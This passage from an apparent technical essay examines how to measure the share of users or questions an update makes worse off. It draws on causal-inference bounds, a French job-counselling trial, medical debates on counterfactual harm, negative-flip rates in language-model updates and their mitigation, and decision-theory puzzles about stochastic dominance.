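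Dividing users into many small groups and adding up the apparent losses would make the lower limit too high, because about half of the groups would look worse by chance even if an update changed nothing. Kallus therefore uses one part of the data to predict who loses and another part to measure the effect on those people. If the predictions are poor, the method tends to understate the lower limit, because the true limit uses the collection of groups with the largest total loss. In a large randomised experiment, a clearly positive result is therefore good evidence of harm even if the prediction model is crude.

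### The French job-seekers

Kallus tried the method on data from a large randomised experiment in France, reported by Behaghel, Crépon and Gurgand (2014) in *Private and Public Provision of Counseling to Job Seekers*. Unemployed people received either the standard public employment service or an offer of intensive counselling, from a public agency or from private firms. Behaghel and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the effects of the two offers. But more people enrolled in the private programme, which implies that the public one had about twice the effect per participant.

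Kallus considers a hypothetical government that offers the private programme and might switch everyone to the public one. Success means finding a new job within six months. The switch raises the success rate by an estimated 1.22 percentage points (90 per cent confidence interval −0.35 to 2.8), a relative increase of 4.9 per cent, so roughly a quarter of people find work under each programme. If the gain is real, the public programme dominates, because a higher success rate is enough for dominance when there are only two outcomes.

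Without covariates, the share made worse off could be anywhere from zero to about 25 per cent, since only people who would have found work under the private programme can lose by the switch. Kallus then added covariates recorded before the experiment, including age, education, work experience, number of children, region, national origin, salary target and reason for unemployment. The lower limit and the lower end of its confidence interval both became positive, so some people who would otherwise have found a job would remain unemployed after the switch. The same was true of switching from the standard service to either intensive programme. Because the covariates were only weakly informative, the results establish that some people would be harmed but not how common this is.

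In *Treatment Effect Risk*, Kallus instead ranked people by the predicted effect of the switch on them. Among the 56 per cent with the lowest predictions, the average effect was negative at 90 per cent confidence. Ranking people using only four covariates (age, dropping out of high school, African origin and residence in the Paris region) showed no significant sign of risk, so a study with few covariates could easily have missed the problem.

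The switch can harm at most about a quarter of all job-seekers, because only they had a success to lose. The 56 per cent figure is not the share of people harmed, since a group's average can be negative even when most of its members are unaffected and some gain.

Kallus thinks the method is particularly relevant to online platforms, where companies often roll out changes that have small average benefits but could make many users worse off. Little of the data from tests of these changes is public.

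### Assumptions that would identify the fraction

An evaluator who wants a single number has to assume something about how each user's two outcomes are related.

The simplest assumption is that the new policy harms nobody, which economists call *monotone treatment response*. Richardson and colleagues give the annual flu vaccine as a plausible case, because there was no evidence that it raises anyone's chance of catching flu. A software change might qualify if it activates only after the old system has returned an error, because users who got a good answer before would still get it. There is no such reason to assume that an update that changes every answer harms nobody, and doing so would be circular.

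Another common assumption is *rank preservation*, also called rank invariance, which means that a user at the 30th percentile under one policy would be at the 30th percentile under the other. Combined with dominance, it also implies that no user is worse off, because every user stays at the same quantile and every quantile is at least as high as before. Callaway (2020), in *Bounds on Distributional Treatment Effect Parameters using Panel Data*, shows how restrictive the assumption is in a study of American workers who lost their jobs in the Great Recession. It would mean that no top earner could end up unemployed or in part-time work after losing a job, and that no two workers could swap ranks.

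Rank preservation is more credible when a change affects everyone in nearly the same way, for example by cutting each user's waiting time by a tenth. We can check it in an A/B test, because if ranks are preserved, the top tenth of users in each arm should have the same mix of ages, languages and prior experience. A clear difference would refute the assumption, but finding none wouldn't prove it, since users with the same characteristics could have swapped ranks.

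We could instead assume that, within each group, success under one policy is independent of success under the other. The fraction of users made worse off is then $\sum_c p_c\,\mu_0(c)(1-\mu_1(c))$, which is 5 per cent in group A, 27 per cent in group B and 16 per cent overall. The assumption is reasonable if outcomes within a group depend only on chance, as when two language models answer the same prompt with separate random numbers. It is less reasonable for people. Patient users may do well under both policies, which would lower the true fraction, or some users may have learned habits that suit only the old policy, which would raise it.

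Callaway takes a more cautious approach and uses each worker's earnings history. Displaced workers earned on average 34 per cent less in 2011 than they would have if they had kept their jobs. Without more assumptions, the share who earned more than they would have could be anywhere from 0 to 81 per cent. Callaway then assumes that, for workers who keep their jobs, the relation between earnings ranks in one period and the next is stable over time. He can measure this relation in earlier periods and use a displaced worker's previous earnings as some indication of what they would be earning now. Under this assumption, at least 10 per cent earned more than they would have. A company with several months of scores for each user before an update could apply the same method, provided users' habits weren't already changing.

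### The medical dispute over counterfactual harm

Researchers in medicine disagree about whether decisions should depend on the fraction of patients made worse off. Mueller and Pearl (2022) argue in *Personalized Decision Making* that they should. They imagine a trial in which 10 per cent of patients die with a drug and 10 per cent die without it. The drug may have no effect on who dies, or it may save a tenth of patients and kill another tenth. If it also relieves pain, they expect everyone to want it in the first case, but expect patients with mild pain to refuse it in the second.

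A critic can reply that the patient's chance of dying is 10 per cent in every case, with or without the drug. A patient who cares only about surviving and avoiding pain should take it. Refusing makes sense only if a death caused by the drug is worse than an equally likely death from the disease.

#### The trial with identical averages

Mueller and Pearl's stronger example adds survey data to an invented drug trial. In the trial, 49 per cent of men survive with the drug and 21 per cent without it, and the figures for women are practically the same. In the survey, patients choose for themselves, and 70 per cent of each sex take the drug. Seventy per cent of the men survive whether or not they take it, while among women 27 per cent of takers and 70 per cent of avoiders survive.

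From the trial and the survey together, we can work out what would have happened to each group under the other choice:

| | Share of that sex | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who take it | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Men who avoid it | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Women who take it | 70% | 27% | 0% |
| Women who avoid it | 30% | 100% | 70% |

Men who choose the drug and survive make up 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of all men. The trial found that only 49 per cent of all men survive with the drug, so none of the avoiders would survive if they took it. Yet 70 per cent of avoiders, or 21 per cent of all men, survive without the drug, so it would kill them. The same arithmetic shows that the drug would kill no women. The trial alone couldn't have shown this difference between the sexes.

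Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, accept the arithmetic but deny that it requires the concept of counterfactual harm. An analyst who compares only averages can use the survey too, by treating a patient's intention as a covariate. The drug raises the death rate by 70 percentage points among men who would avoid it and lowers it by the same amount among men who would take it, so the comparison reveals the harm and identifies whom not to treat. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that the two approaches detect harm in exactly the same cases when given the same data of both kinds. This agrees with Kallus's lower limit, which is positive only if some group's average falls.

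They also point out that the example is unusual. Every man who avoided the drug would have died if treated, and every man who took it would have died without it. Without such certainties, Mueller and Pearl could calculate only a range for the fraction, not an exact value.

#### When the two approaches recommend different treatments

The approaches can still lead to different decisions. Suppose doctors can't learn the men's intentions and must treat all of them or none. The drug saves 49 per cent and kills 21 per cent. A doctor who counts each death the drug causes as heavily as three lives saved will reject it, since 49 is less than 3 × 21. Survival is then 21 per cent instead of 49, which means 28 more deaths per hundred men. Sarvet and Stensrud write in their earlier paper that if policy-makers optimise for counterfactual harm, "in general, more people will die."

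A defender may answer that a duty not to harm justifies accepting the extra deaths. Sarvet and Stensrud, who say they promote neither approach, reply that nobody can check whether such a policy achieved its aim, because no patient learns whether they were one of those the drug would kill. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), by Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn, makes the same objection. Sarvet and Stensrud add that ordinary standards of care already allow some counterfactual harm, since doctors may prescribe either of two treatments with equal average results, even if some patients would have done better on the other.

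The case for weighing harm is stronger when doing so sacrifices little benefit. *Counterfactual harm* applies a harm-averse rule to choosing drug doses, using a model fitted to trial data, and finds doses that are significantly less harmful with no loss of efficacy, so choosing them causes no extra deaths. But the estimates of harm depend on the model's assumptions about how each patient would respond to other doses, which the trial can't confirm.

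#### Deciding with only an upper limit

Critics also object that a rule based on an unknown fraction will usually give no answer. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, reply that a decision may need only an upper limit. If each harmed patient counts as much as three who benefit, treatment is justified whenever the fraction harmed is less than half the average gain. They keep the trial's rates of 49 and 21 per cent, so the fraction must be below 14 per cent, and invent a less extreme survey:

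| Evidence and assumptions | Possible share harmed | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Trial only | 0–21% | undecided |
| Trial and survey | 0–16% | undecided |
| Both, and treatment lowers no patient's chance of recovery | 0–11.5% | treat |
| Both, and treatment harms nobody | 0% | treat |

The assumption in the third row, *stochastic monotonicity*, is the medical counterpart of per-user expected improvement, so a patient can still do worse by chance in a single case. The survey can refute this assumption but can't prove it. The assumption fails in Mueller and Pearl's example, where 70 per cent of men survive when they choose for themselves whether to take the drug, which is more than would survive if all of them took it or none did.

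Watson and Beckers also show that, under stochastic monotonicity, the share harmed is at most $(1 - g)/4$, where $g$ is the average gain, if the remaining randomness in the two outcomes is independent. For example, if an update raises the success rate from 50 to 60 per cent without lowering any user's chance of success, at most 22.5 per cent of users are worse off. Based on the success rates alone, the share could be as high as 40 per cent.

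That still wouldn't satisfy a developer who thinks one loss matters as much as three gains, because the limit would have to be below 5 per cent. Such a developer could approve an update from this formula alone only if the gain were more than 33 points, far more than most updates achieve. For smaller gains, they would need better evidence about individual cases, ideally results for the same case under both policies. Doctors can't get this for a patient, but a developer can by giving the same stored question to two language models.

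## What happens to individual questions when a language model is updated

If answers can only be right or wrong, an updated model that is more accurate on a benchmark stochastically dominates the old model on that benchmark. Running both models on the same questions shows whether individual answers also improved. In one study of thirty such comparisons, accuracy rose in all but one, but the answers to between about 2 and 14 per cent of all questions went from right to wrong.

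*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term *negative flip* for a change from a right answer to a wrong one. The paper studied image classifiers, but the term is now also used for language models. A change from wrong to right is a *positive flip*. The change in accuracy equals the share of positive flips minus the share of negative flips, so a two-point gain doesn't show how many answers became wrong.

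Published flip rates differ in their denominator. Yan and colleagues divide by all the questions, while Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the questions the old model got right. The two rates differ greatly when the old model gets few questions right. On MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, the update from Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 raised accuracy by 1.8 points, but the new model got 248 of the 449 questions the old one had answered correctly wrong. The flip rate is about 5 per cent by Yan and colleagues' definition and 55 per cent by Sheng and Lu's.

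### Flip rates in recent updates

Sheng and Lu tested five updates within model families on six benchmarks. The models are small (7 to 9 billion parameters) and no longer recent (December 2023 to April 2025). Each model answered each question once at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable next token. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, followed by the share of the old model's right answers that the new model got wrong. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, GSM8K has school mathematics problems, and MBPP has short programming tasks.

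| Update | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | MATH | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1 / 29.3% | +3.1 / 2.6% | +7.5 / 5.2% | +2.8 / 13.5% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 / 29.1% | +4.8 / 8.1% | +23.6 / 20.0% | +2.2 / 10.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +1.8 / 28.3% | +12.7 / 23.6% | +1.8 / 55.2% | +9.4 / 14.0% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2 / 27.4% | +9.2 / 4.2% | +19.6 / 6.1% | +8.5 / 11.7% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 / 24.7% | +35.6 / 4.9% | +32.0 / 17.7% | +15.0 / 12.9% |

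On these four benchmarks and the two others (GPQA and HumanEval), the new model was more accurate in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but all 30 had negative flips. Even Gemma 2, which gained 35.6 points on GSM8K, wrongly answered 32 of the 657 questions its predecessor had answered correctly.

Negative flips can't outnumber the new model's wrong answers. Today's strongest models get few questions wrong on benchmarks like GSM8K, so they can't have many negative flips there, but they may on harder questions.

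Commercial models have negative flips too. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) asked successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama to grade passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query. A grade was right if it matched a human assessor's. From Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5, with one standard prompt, the share of matches rose from 46.8 to 54.1 per cent on one set of queries and from 58.8 to 62.0 per cent on another, but the regression rate was still 5.7 per cent. When they repeated the test three times with each Gemini Flash model, the share of matches varied by less than 0.1 points, so the totals are reliable, though individual grades could still have changed between runs and cancelled out.

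In their results, whether one model dominates another also depends on the prompt and the scoring rule. From GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, matches on the first set of queries fell from 55.8 to 35.6 per cent with one prompt and rose from 39.0 to 45.1 per cent with a second, so the older model dominates with the first prompt and the newer model with the second. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, on the second set of queries and with the second prompt, matches rose from 52.9 to 54.1 per cent, but the average distance from the human grade also rose, from 0.627 to 0.638. The newer Gemini model therefore dominates if a grade is simply right or wrong, but not if smaller errors count as better than larger ones, because a dominating model can't have a larger average error.

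Changing what surrounds a model can have similar effects. Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, gave AI agents libraries of written instructions, or "skills", for office tasks. Across eighteen combinations of agent, library and benchmark, the agents solved 553 tasks they had failed without the skills and failed 324 they had solved. The pass rate rose in all eighteen, but with every library, agents failed at least two tasks they had solved without it. With one library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 59 spreadsheet tasks it had previously failed and failed 16 it had previously solved. Each agent attempted each task only once per condition, so some changes are probably due to luck.

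A flip in one part of a larger system may not change the answer the user sees. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines systems that search for passages and pass them to a language model. It counts the questions for which a newer search method misses a relevant passage that the old one found. The final answer went from right to wrong for only 15 to 21 per cent of these questions, mostly because the language model was already getting the others wrong.

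### Lucky guesses and retraining

Some negative flips are lucky guesses that didn't repeat. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate how many to expect. They assume that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among $k$ options. If its accuracy is $a$, it guesses correctly on a share $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of questions, since there are $k-1$ wrong guesses for every right one. A lucky guess by the old model followed by a wrong answer from the new one then happens on a share

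$$\frac{1-a_{\text{old}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{new}})$$

of questions, if the two models guess independently.

By this formula, guessing would account for about 110 of the 365 flips Sheng and Lu counted from Qwen 2.5 to 3 on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, and for about 157 of the 277 from Llama 3 to 3.1. On GPQA, a very hard science test with four options, the formula predicts 63 flips for the Qwen update, and there were 61, so those flips are no evidence that the model lost knowledge. On GSM8K and MATH, a model has to produce the answer itself, so this kind of guessing explains very few of the flips.

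Harmon and colleagues applied the correction to almost 30 cases where a developer had trained an existing model further. They found low to moderate forgetting, with the larger losses mostly in questions about culture and general knowledge, and often large gains in mathematics and logic. Larger models forgot less. They argue that averages are a poor measure here because remembering one fact, such as the name of a US president, doesn't make up for forgetting another. But a wrong answer may not mean the knowledge is gone. Some models trained further on code answered a question about a president and then went on to write code, which made the answer hard to extract.

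Flips also occur when a developer repeats the same training. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Each was right on 78.3 per cent of images, but they disagreed on 10.4 per cent, so replacing one with the other would produce about 5 per cent negative flips. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) reports flips on 2 to 4 per cent of examples in four language tasks after changing only the random seed used in training. These flips don't mean that the new training recipe is worse at anything in particular, but they still affect users who relied on the lost answers.

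Models also lose correct answers within a single training run. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that up to 25 per cent of the questions in a benchmark were answered correctly at some checkpoint during training but incorrectly at the end. With many checkpoints, though, a model has many chances to get a question right by luck.

### Ten answers to each question

We need several answers to each question to separate real changes from luck. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) sampled ten answers per question from each model at temperature 0.7, using 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. The study was preregistered and compared Llama 3 with 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, all at 7 or 8 billion parameters. It tests something close to per-user expected improvement, with prompts in place of users, because it compares average success on each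 question.

Cacioli classified the changes with the *reliable change index*, which clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. If $p$ is the share of the ten answers that are right, the index for a question is

$$\text{RCI} = \frac{p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}}{S_{\text{diff}}}, \qquad S_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\text{SEM}_{\text{old}}^2 + \text{SEM}_{\text{new}}^2}.$$

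SEM is each model's standard error of measurement, $\text{SD}(p)\sqrt{1-r}$, where $\text{SD}(p)$ is the standard deviation of $p$ across questions and the reliability $r$ measures how well five of a model's answers to each question agree with the other five. A question has reliably improved if the index is above 1.96 and reliably deteriorated if it is below −1.96. For Llama, $S_{\text{diff}}$ is 0.085, so $p$ must change by more than 0.167, or at least two answers in ten. For Qwen, the cut-off is 0.107, which also requires a change of at least two answers in ten.

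| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Reliably improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Reliably deteriorated | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| No reliable change | 78.7% | 72.0% |

Both updates raised overall accuracy, so both new models dominate the old ones on these questions, but accuracy fell on almost as many questions as it rose on. Most of the questions without a reliable change could not show one, because both versions got them right all ten times or wrong all ten times. There were 1,048 such questions in the Llama comparison and 1,348 in the Qwen comparison.

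The losses were concentrated in particular subjects. Llama 3.1 had about two improvements for every three deteriorations in physics but gained in the other three subjects. Qwen 3 gained in physics but had about four improvements for every five deteriorations in law. Overall accuracy does not show that someone who used Llama only for physics would probably have been better off with the old version.

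#### How much of the deterioration is real?

The index too readily counts differences as reliable changes on questions of middling difficulty. It uses one measurement error for all questions, and that error is small (about 0.06 for each Llama model) because so many questions are always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, its share of correct answers in ten tries has a standard error of 0.16. Two versions that are each right half the time would differ by two or more answers in about 50 per cent of comparisons, and each such difference would count as a reliable change. Cacioli reports that estimating the error separately by difficulty finds even more reliable change, but that result doesn't remove the problem for questions like these.

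Cacioli also shuffled the version labels 1,000 times to estimate the counts expected by chance. Qwen's 306 improvements exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled counts, which was 299. Its 254 deteriorations did not, so by this test they could be due to chance.

I don't think that means they are noise. We'd expect the figure of 299 if each shuffle swapped the labels of whole questions. The 560 changed questions would fall into the two groups at random, with an average of 280 in each and a 95th percentile of about 299 for either group. Such a shuffle keeps the size of every change the same, so it can test whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other, but not whether the changes are larger than sampling noise.

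The sizes of the changes are better evidence that they are real. Of the 560 changed questions, 472 (84.3 per cent) shifted by at least four answers in ten. Only 306 questions improved, so at least 166, or 8 per cent of the benchmark, got worse by that much. If a question's true success rate hadn't changed, the chance of losing four or more answers would be at most 6 per cent, so we would expect fewer than 40 such losses among the 652 questions with room to change. Most of the large deteriorations in Qwen must therefore be real.

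The case for Llama is weaker because its changes were smaller (the median reliable change was five answers in ten, compared with nine for Qwen) and the reported counts don't agree. The percentages in the table correspond to 220 improvements and 206 deteriorations, but the shuffling test uses 321 and 270. Only the counts used in the test exceed its 95th percentile of 229.

Accuracy mostly fell on questions that the old model nearly always got right and mostly rose on those it nearly always got wrong. Some of this is unavoidable, because a score of zero or ten out of ten can change in only one direction. That limit doesn't explain why Llama got worse at physics while Qwen got worse at law.

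#### What a single run misses

Most studies of negative flips use one answer per question at temperature 0. For the Llama models, Cacioli compared such runs with the ten-sample results. The single runs flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of those (25 per cent) showed no reliable change over ten samples. They also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed (42 per cent), though some of those 179 may be false positives from the index itself. If a company serves its model at temperature 0, its users will see the same flips as a single run. But for a model that samples its answers, a list of negative flips from single runs will contain many of the wrong questions.

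### Sending risky questions back to the old model

If a developer could tell which answers an update probably made worse, the old model could answer those questions instead. Sheng and Lu tested several signals for predicting this. The simplest is the new model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. Others compare the two versions, for example by measuring how much more probable the new answer is under the new model than under the old one.

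No signal was best everywhere. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics, while comparisons between versions more often helped with harder mathematics and code. A bigger difficulty is that the developer doesn't know in advance which questions the old model gets right. Among MMLU-Pro questions that the old model got right, the new model was less confident on a negative flip than on a retained answer about 83 per cent of the time. Across all the questions, the same signal ranked a flip as riskier than another question only about 61 per cent of the time (chance would give 50 per cent), presumably because the new model is also unsure about questions that both versions get wrong.

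Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10 per cent of questions to the old model. This repairs some negative flips but also loses some positive flips, where only the new model was right. They highlight three cases, each using a signal that compares the old and new models. The numbers of answers lost are calculated from their percentages.

| Update and benchmark | Negative flips repaired | Right answers lost | Change in accuracy |
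|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 12 of 45 | about 16 | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 8 of 26 | about 8 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 5 of 17 | about 2 | +1.8 points |

Only the Gemma case gave a clear net gain, of three programming tasks out of 164. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose in advance might do worse. In the Qwen case, plain confidence would have repaired 18 flips instead of 12. The developer must also keep the old model in service, and signals that compare versions require running both models on every question.

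An evaluator who counts each loss three times as heavily as each gain could still accept the result in the first row, since repairing 12 flips would then be worth giving up 16 right answers.

### Training the new model to keep old right answers

The alternative is to prevent flips during training. Most methods use *distillation*, which trains one model to reproduce another's output probabilities. Ordinary distillation from the old model would copy its mistakes as well, so Yan and colleagues proposed *focal distillation*, which gives extra weight to examples the old model got right. To the usual training loss they add

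$$\sum_i \big[\alpha + \beta \cdot \mathbf{1}(\text{old model right on } i)\big]\, D_i,$$

where $D_i$ measures how far the two models' outputs differ on example $i$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the old model was right and 0 otherwise. The best results came with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 5$, so examples the old model had right counted six times as much as the others. Distilling only on those examples worked much less well, apparently because the new model has to learn the old one's general behaviour to reproduce its successes.

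Later work adapted the idea to language. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) trains a small add-on to the new model. Where the model being trained predicts the next token wrongly, the add-on pulls it towards the old model, and everywhere else towards the ordinary updated model. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) deals with image classifiers that must learn new categories. It adds a fixed bonus to the new categories' scores during training only, which forces the model to separate the old categories more sharply. It also distils from both the old model and an ordinary new one, so that performance on the new categories doesn't drop too much.

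The table compares ordinary training with each method. Flips are shares of all test cases.

| Method | Update | Negative flips | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | small to larger image classifier | 4.9% to 2.9% | 74.2% to 73.7% |
| Xie and colleagues, distillation | BERT base to large, average of seven language tasks | 4.6% to 2.9% | 86.1% to 87.3% |
| Echterhoff and colleagues | Llama 1 to 2, sentence completion | 10.3% to 6.1% | 72.9% to 79.5% |
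| Echterhoff and colleagues | Phi 1 to 1.5, GSM8K | 2.01% to 1.97% | 30.0% to 27.0% |
| Ricci and colleagues, main variant | image classifier with new categories | 9.2% to 6.1% | 67.1% to 67.2% |
| Ricci and colleagues, second variant | the same | 9.2% to 6.0% | 67.1% to 65.9% |

Accuracy often falls only slightly, and some methods even raise it. Part of those gains may come from extra training, since Xie and colleagues trained for more passes through the data when distilling, and Echterhoff and colleagues started from a model that had already finished its ordinary training. The approach fails in the Phi row, where Phi 1 solved only 3.4 per cent of the GSM8K problems. It had few correct answers to preserve, and imitating it lowered accuracy by three points while barely reducing flips.

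Combining several models also reduces flips. When Yan and colleagues averaged 16 networks for both the old and the new classifier, flips fell to 1.6 per cent and accuracy rose to 77.8 per cent, but the new classifier was sixteen times as large. Many flips come from the randomness of individual training runs, and averaging cancels much of it.

Preference training, such as RLHF, has no fixed right answers. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) counts a negative flip when a judge prefers the earlier model's answer to the new one's. Its method distils from the earlier model only where the new one seems to have got worse. On a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, with one training method and GPT-4 Turbo as judge, flips fell from 32.2 to 28.3 per cent, but so did the new model's win rate, from 50.0 to 44.1 per cent. The win rate rose in most of their other tests. These rates include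 sampling noise and judge error, as the HarmBench comparisons did.

### A cap on lost answers

Distillation discourages negative flips but doesn't limit how many occur. Xie and colleagues first formulated the problem more strictly, minimising the new model's training error subject to a negative flip rate of zero, or of at most some constant $C$. This cap would directly limit the fraction of questions made worse, but they couldn't train on it because the number of flips changes in jumps and so provides no gradient. They used a distillation penalty instead.

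A developer can instead apply the limit after training, by refusing to release a version that fails too many questions the old version got right. *AgentDevel* (2026) describes such a procedure for AI agents. Each round produces one candidate, and the decision to promote or discard it depends mainly on which examples went from pass to fail and which from fail to pass.

Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, caps the share of right answers lost as part of the update. The aim is to get a model that answers questions about images to choose "none of the above" when a question has no valid answer. Zhang leaves the model unchanged and adds a filter that scores how answerable each question looks and replaces the answer with "none of the above" if the score is below a threshold. Zhang uses a separate set of questions to set the threshold as high as possible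 without losing more than a chosen share of right answers.

| Version | Right answers lost, of 5,626 questions | Correct abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 54.6% |
| Filter, no losses allowed | 0 | 61.9% |
| Filter, up to 0.5% allowed | 8 | 74.1% |
| Filter, default threshold | 298 | 92.2% |
| A competing method that retrains the model | 62 | 64.7% |

Capping losses at zero lowers correct abstention by about 30 points compared with the default threshold (last column). The filter can't correct wrong answers. The competing method corrected 41 but lost 62 right ones, so its accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 0.37 points, and accuracy alone would have hidden most of the losses.

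Capping lost right answers at zero on the questions used to set the threshold doesn't guarantee that none will be lost on other questions. When Zhang applied the same procedure to two other models, it lost 2 and 4 right answers. If new groups of images resemble the 183 groups used for calibration, the chance that the filter loses any right answer in a new group is at most 1 in 184. The filter can achieve this because it changes answers only by abstaining, and a higher threshold always means more abstentions. An update that retrains the whole model can change any answer, and the developer has no single threshold to lower to get the old answers back.

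## Comparing gambles state by state or by their distributions

A developer who limits how many of the old model's right answers the new model may get wrong cares which questions the new model gets right, as well as how many. This is easy to understand when different people ask the questions. It is less obvious why someone who chooses once, only for herself, and gets a single result should care which state of the world brings which outcome. Decision theorists widely agree that she has no reason to care if she can rank all the outcomes. They disagree about cases in which two outcomes aren't equally good but neither is better.

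### The case for ignoring states

Tarsney's Tails ticket pays $2 if a coin lands tails and nothing if it lands heads. It stochastically dominates the Heads ticket, which pays $1 on heads, even though the Tails ticket does worse if the coin lands heads. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) give a similar example and conclude that anyone who likes money is rationally required to choose the dominating gamble.

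The argument for ignoring states assumes that the person cares only about the final outcome, and that nothing about the risk except the probabilities should affect how she weighs the outcomes. It follows that two gambles are equally good if they give the same outcomes the same probabilities. Russell calls this principle *Stochasticism* in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*. It applies anonymity to states instead of people, and together with statewise dominance it implies stochastic dominance, as derived earlier.

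An outcome is supposed to include everything that matters to the person choosing, so if she would rather win on heads, perhaps because she called heads, then winning on heads and winning on tails are different outcomes. If she has no such preference, and one ticket pays a prize on heads while another pays the same prize on tails, she knows she will prefer one of them once the coin lands, but until then she has no reason to favour either.

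### Two boxes and a dollar

Suppose someone can have a skiing holiday or a beach holiday and, after thinking it over, prefers neither. She may still not find them equally good. If she did, she would prefer skiing plus a dollar to the beach, since she prefers it to skiing alone. But she may have no preference between those two either. Philosophers call such preferences *incomplete*, and some call the two holidays *on a par*.

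In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) used preferences of this kind to build a puzzle now known as *opaque sweetening*. A fair coin toss determines which of two closed boxes each holiday voucher goes into. The right-hand box also contains a dollar, and she may take one box.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | skiing + $1 | beach + $1 |
| Left box | beach | skiing |

Each box gives her an even chance of either holiday, but only the right box adds a dollar. The right box is as likely as the left to give her something at least as good as skiing, and likewise for the beach. Only the right box can give her a holiday and a dollar, so it stochastically dominates the left. Yet on heads the right box holds skiing plus a dollar and the left holds the beach, and she has no preference between these. On tails the right box holds the beach plus a dollar and the left holds skiing, and again she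 has no preference. So if she could look inside, she would have no preference between the boxes, however the coin had landed.

The puzzle disappears if a rational person must be able to rank every pair of outcomes. Francis and Gustafsson think it far from clear that incomplete preferences are rational, but Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2014) defend such preferences in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. In their example, someone who can't choose between bowling and a picnic needn't go bowling just because the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents. Standard decision theory can't represent this person's preferences, because it gives each outcome a single number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

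### Arguments for the sweetened box

Bales and colleagues set out Hare's main argument for the right box as follows:

1. If you have a reason to choose one option rather than another, and no reason to choose the other rather than it, you ought to choose it.
2. The dollar is a reason to take the right box rather than the left.
3. She has no reason to take the left box rather than the right.

So she ought to take the right box. The chance of skiing is no reason to take the left one, because the right one gives her the same chance.

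Bales and colleagues accept premise 1 but object to counting the dollar as a separate reason. They imagine someone who has lost everything in a fire. A charity tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets a voucher for a casual clothes shop. It adds a dollar to the right-hand box and, if the coin landed heads, a suit to both boxes. This person would much rather have the casual voucher and a suit than anything that includes the suit-shop voucher.

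| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | suit-shop voucher + suit + $1 | casual voucher + $1 |
| Left box | casual voucher + suit | suit-shop voucher |

The left box is clearly the one to take, because only it can hold the best combination, the casual voucher with a suit. Yet counting item by item favors the right box, which gives the same chances of each voucher and of a suit, plus a dollar. So we can't count items separately when the value of one depends on another. This objection is weaker against Hare's own case, where a dollar is presumably worth as much with one holiday as with the other. The example is also no objection to stochastic dominance. The right box doesn't dominate the left, because it has no chance of an outcome as good as the casual voucher with a suit, while the left box has an even chance.

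Hare also argues by analogy with a game that has only one box. A coin decides which holiday is in it, and she can take the box alone or the box and a dollar. She must take the dollar. Her options give the same chances of the same outcomes as in the two-box game, so if only those chances matter, she must take the right-hand box there too.

Hare's theory, *prospectism*, generalises this reasoning. It fills in her missing preferences in every consistent way, each of which gives an ordinary utility function $u$. An option is permissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one of them. Whatever $u$ is,

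$$\tfrac12 u(\text{skiing}+\$1) + \tfrac12 u(\text{beach}+\$1) > \tfrac12 u(\text{beach}) + \tfrac12 u(\text{skiing}),$$

so she may not take the left box. Bader (2018) reaches the same verdict directly from stochastic dominance. Imagine swapping the left box's contents, so that it holds skiing on heads and the beach on tails. The chances stay the same, so by Stochasticism the swapped box is as good as the original. The right box is a dollar better than the swapped one in both states.

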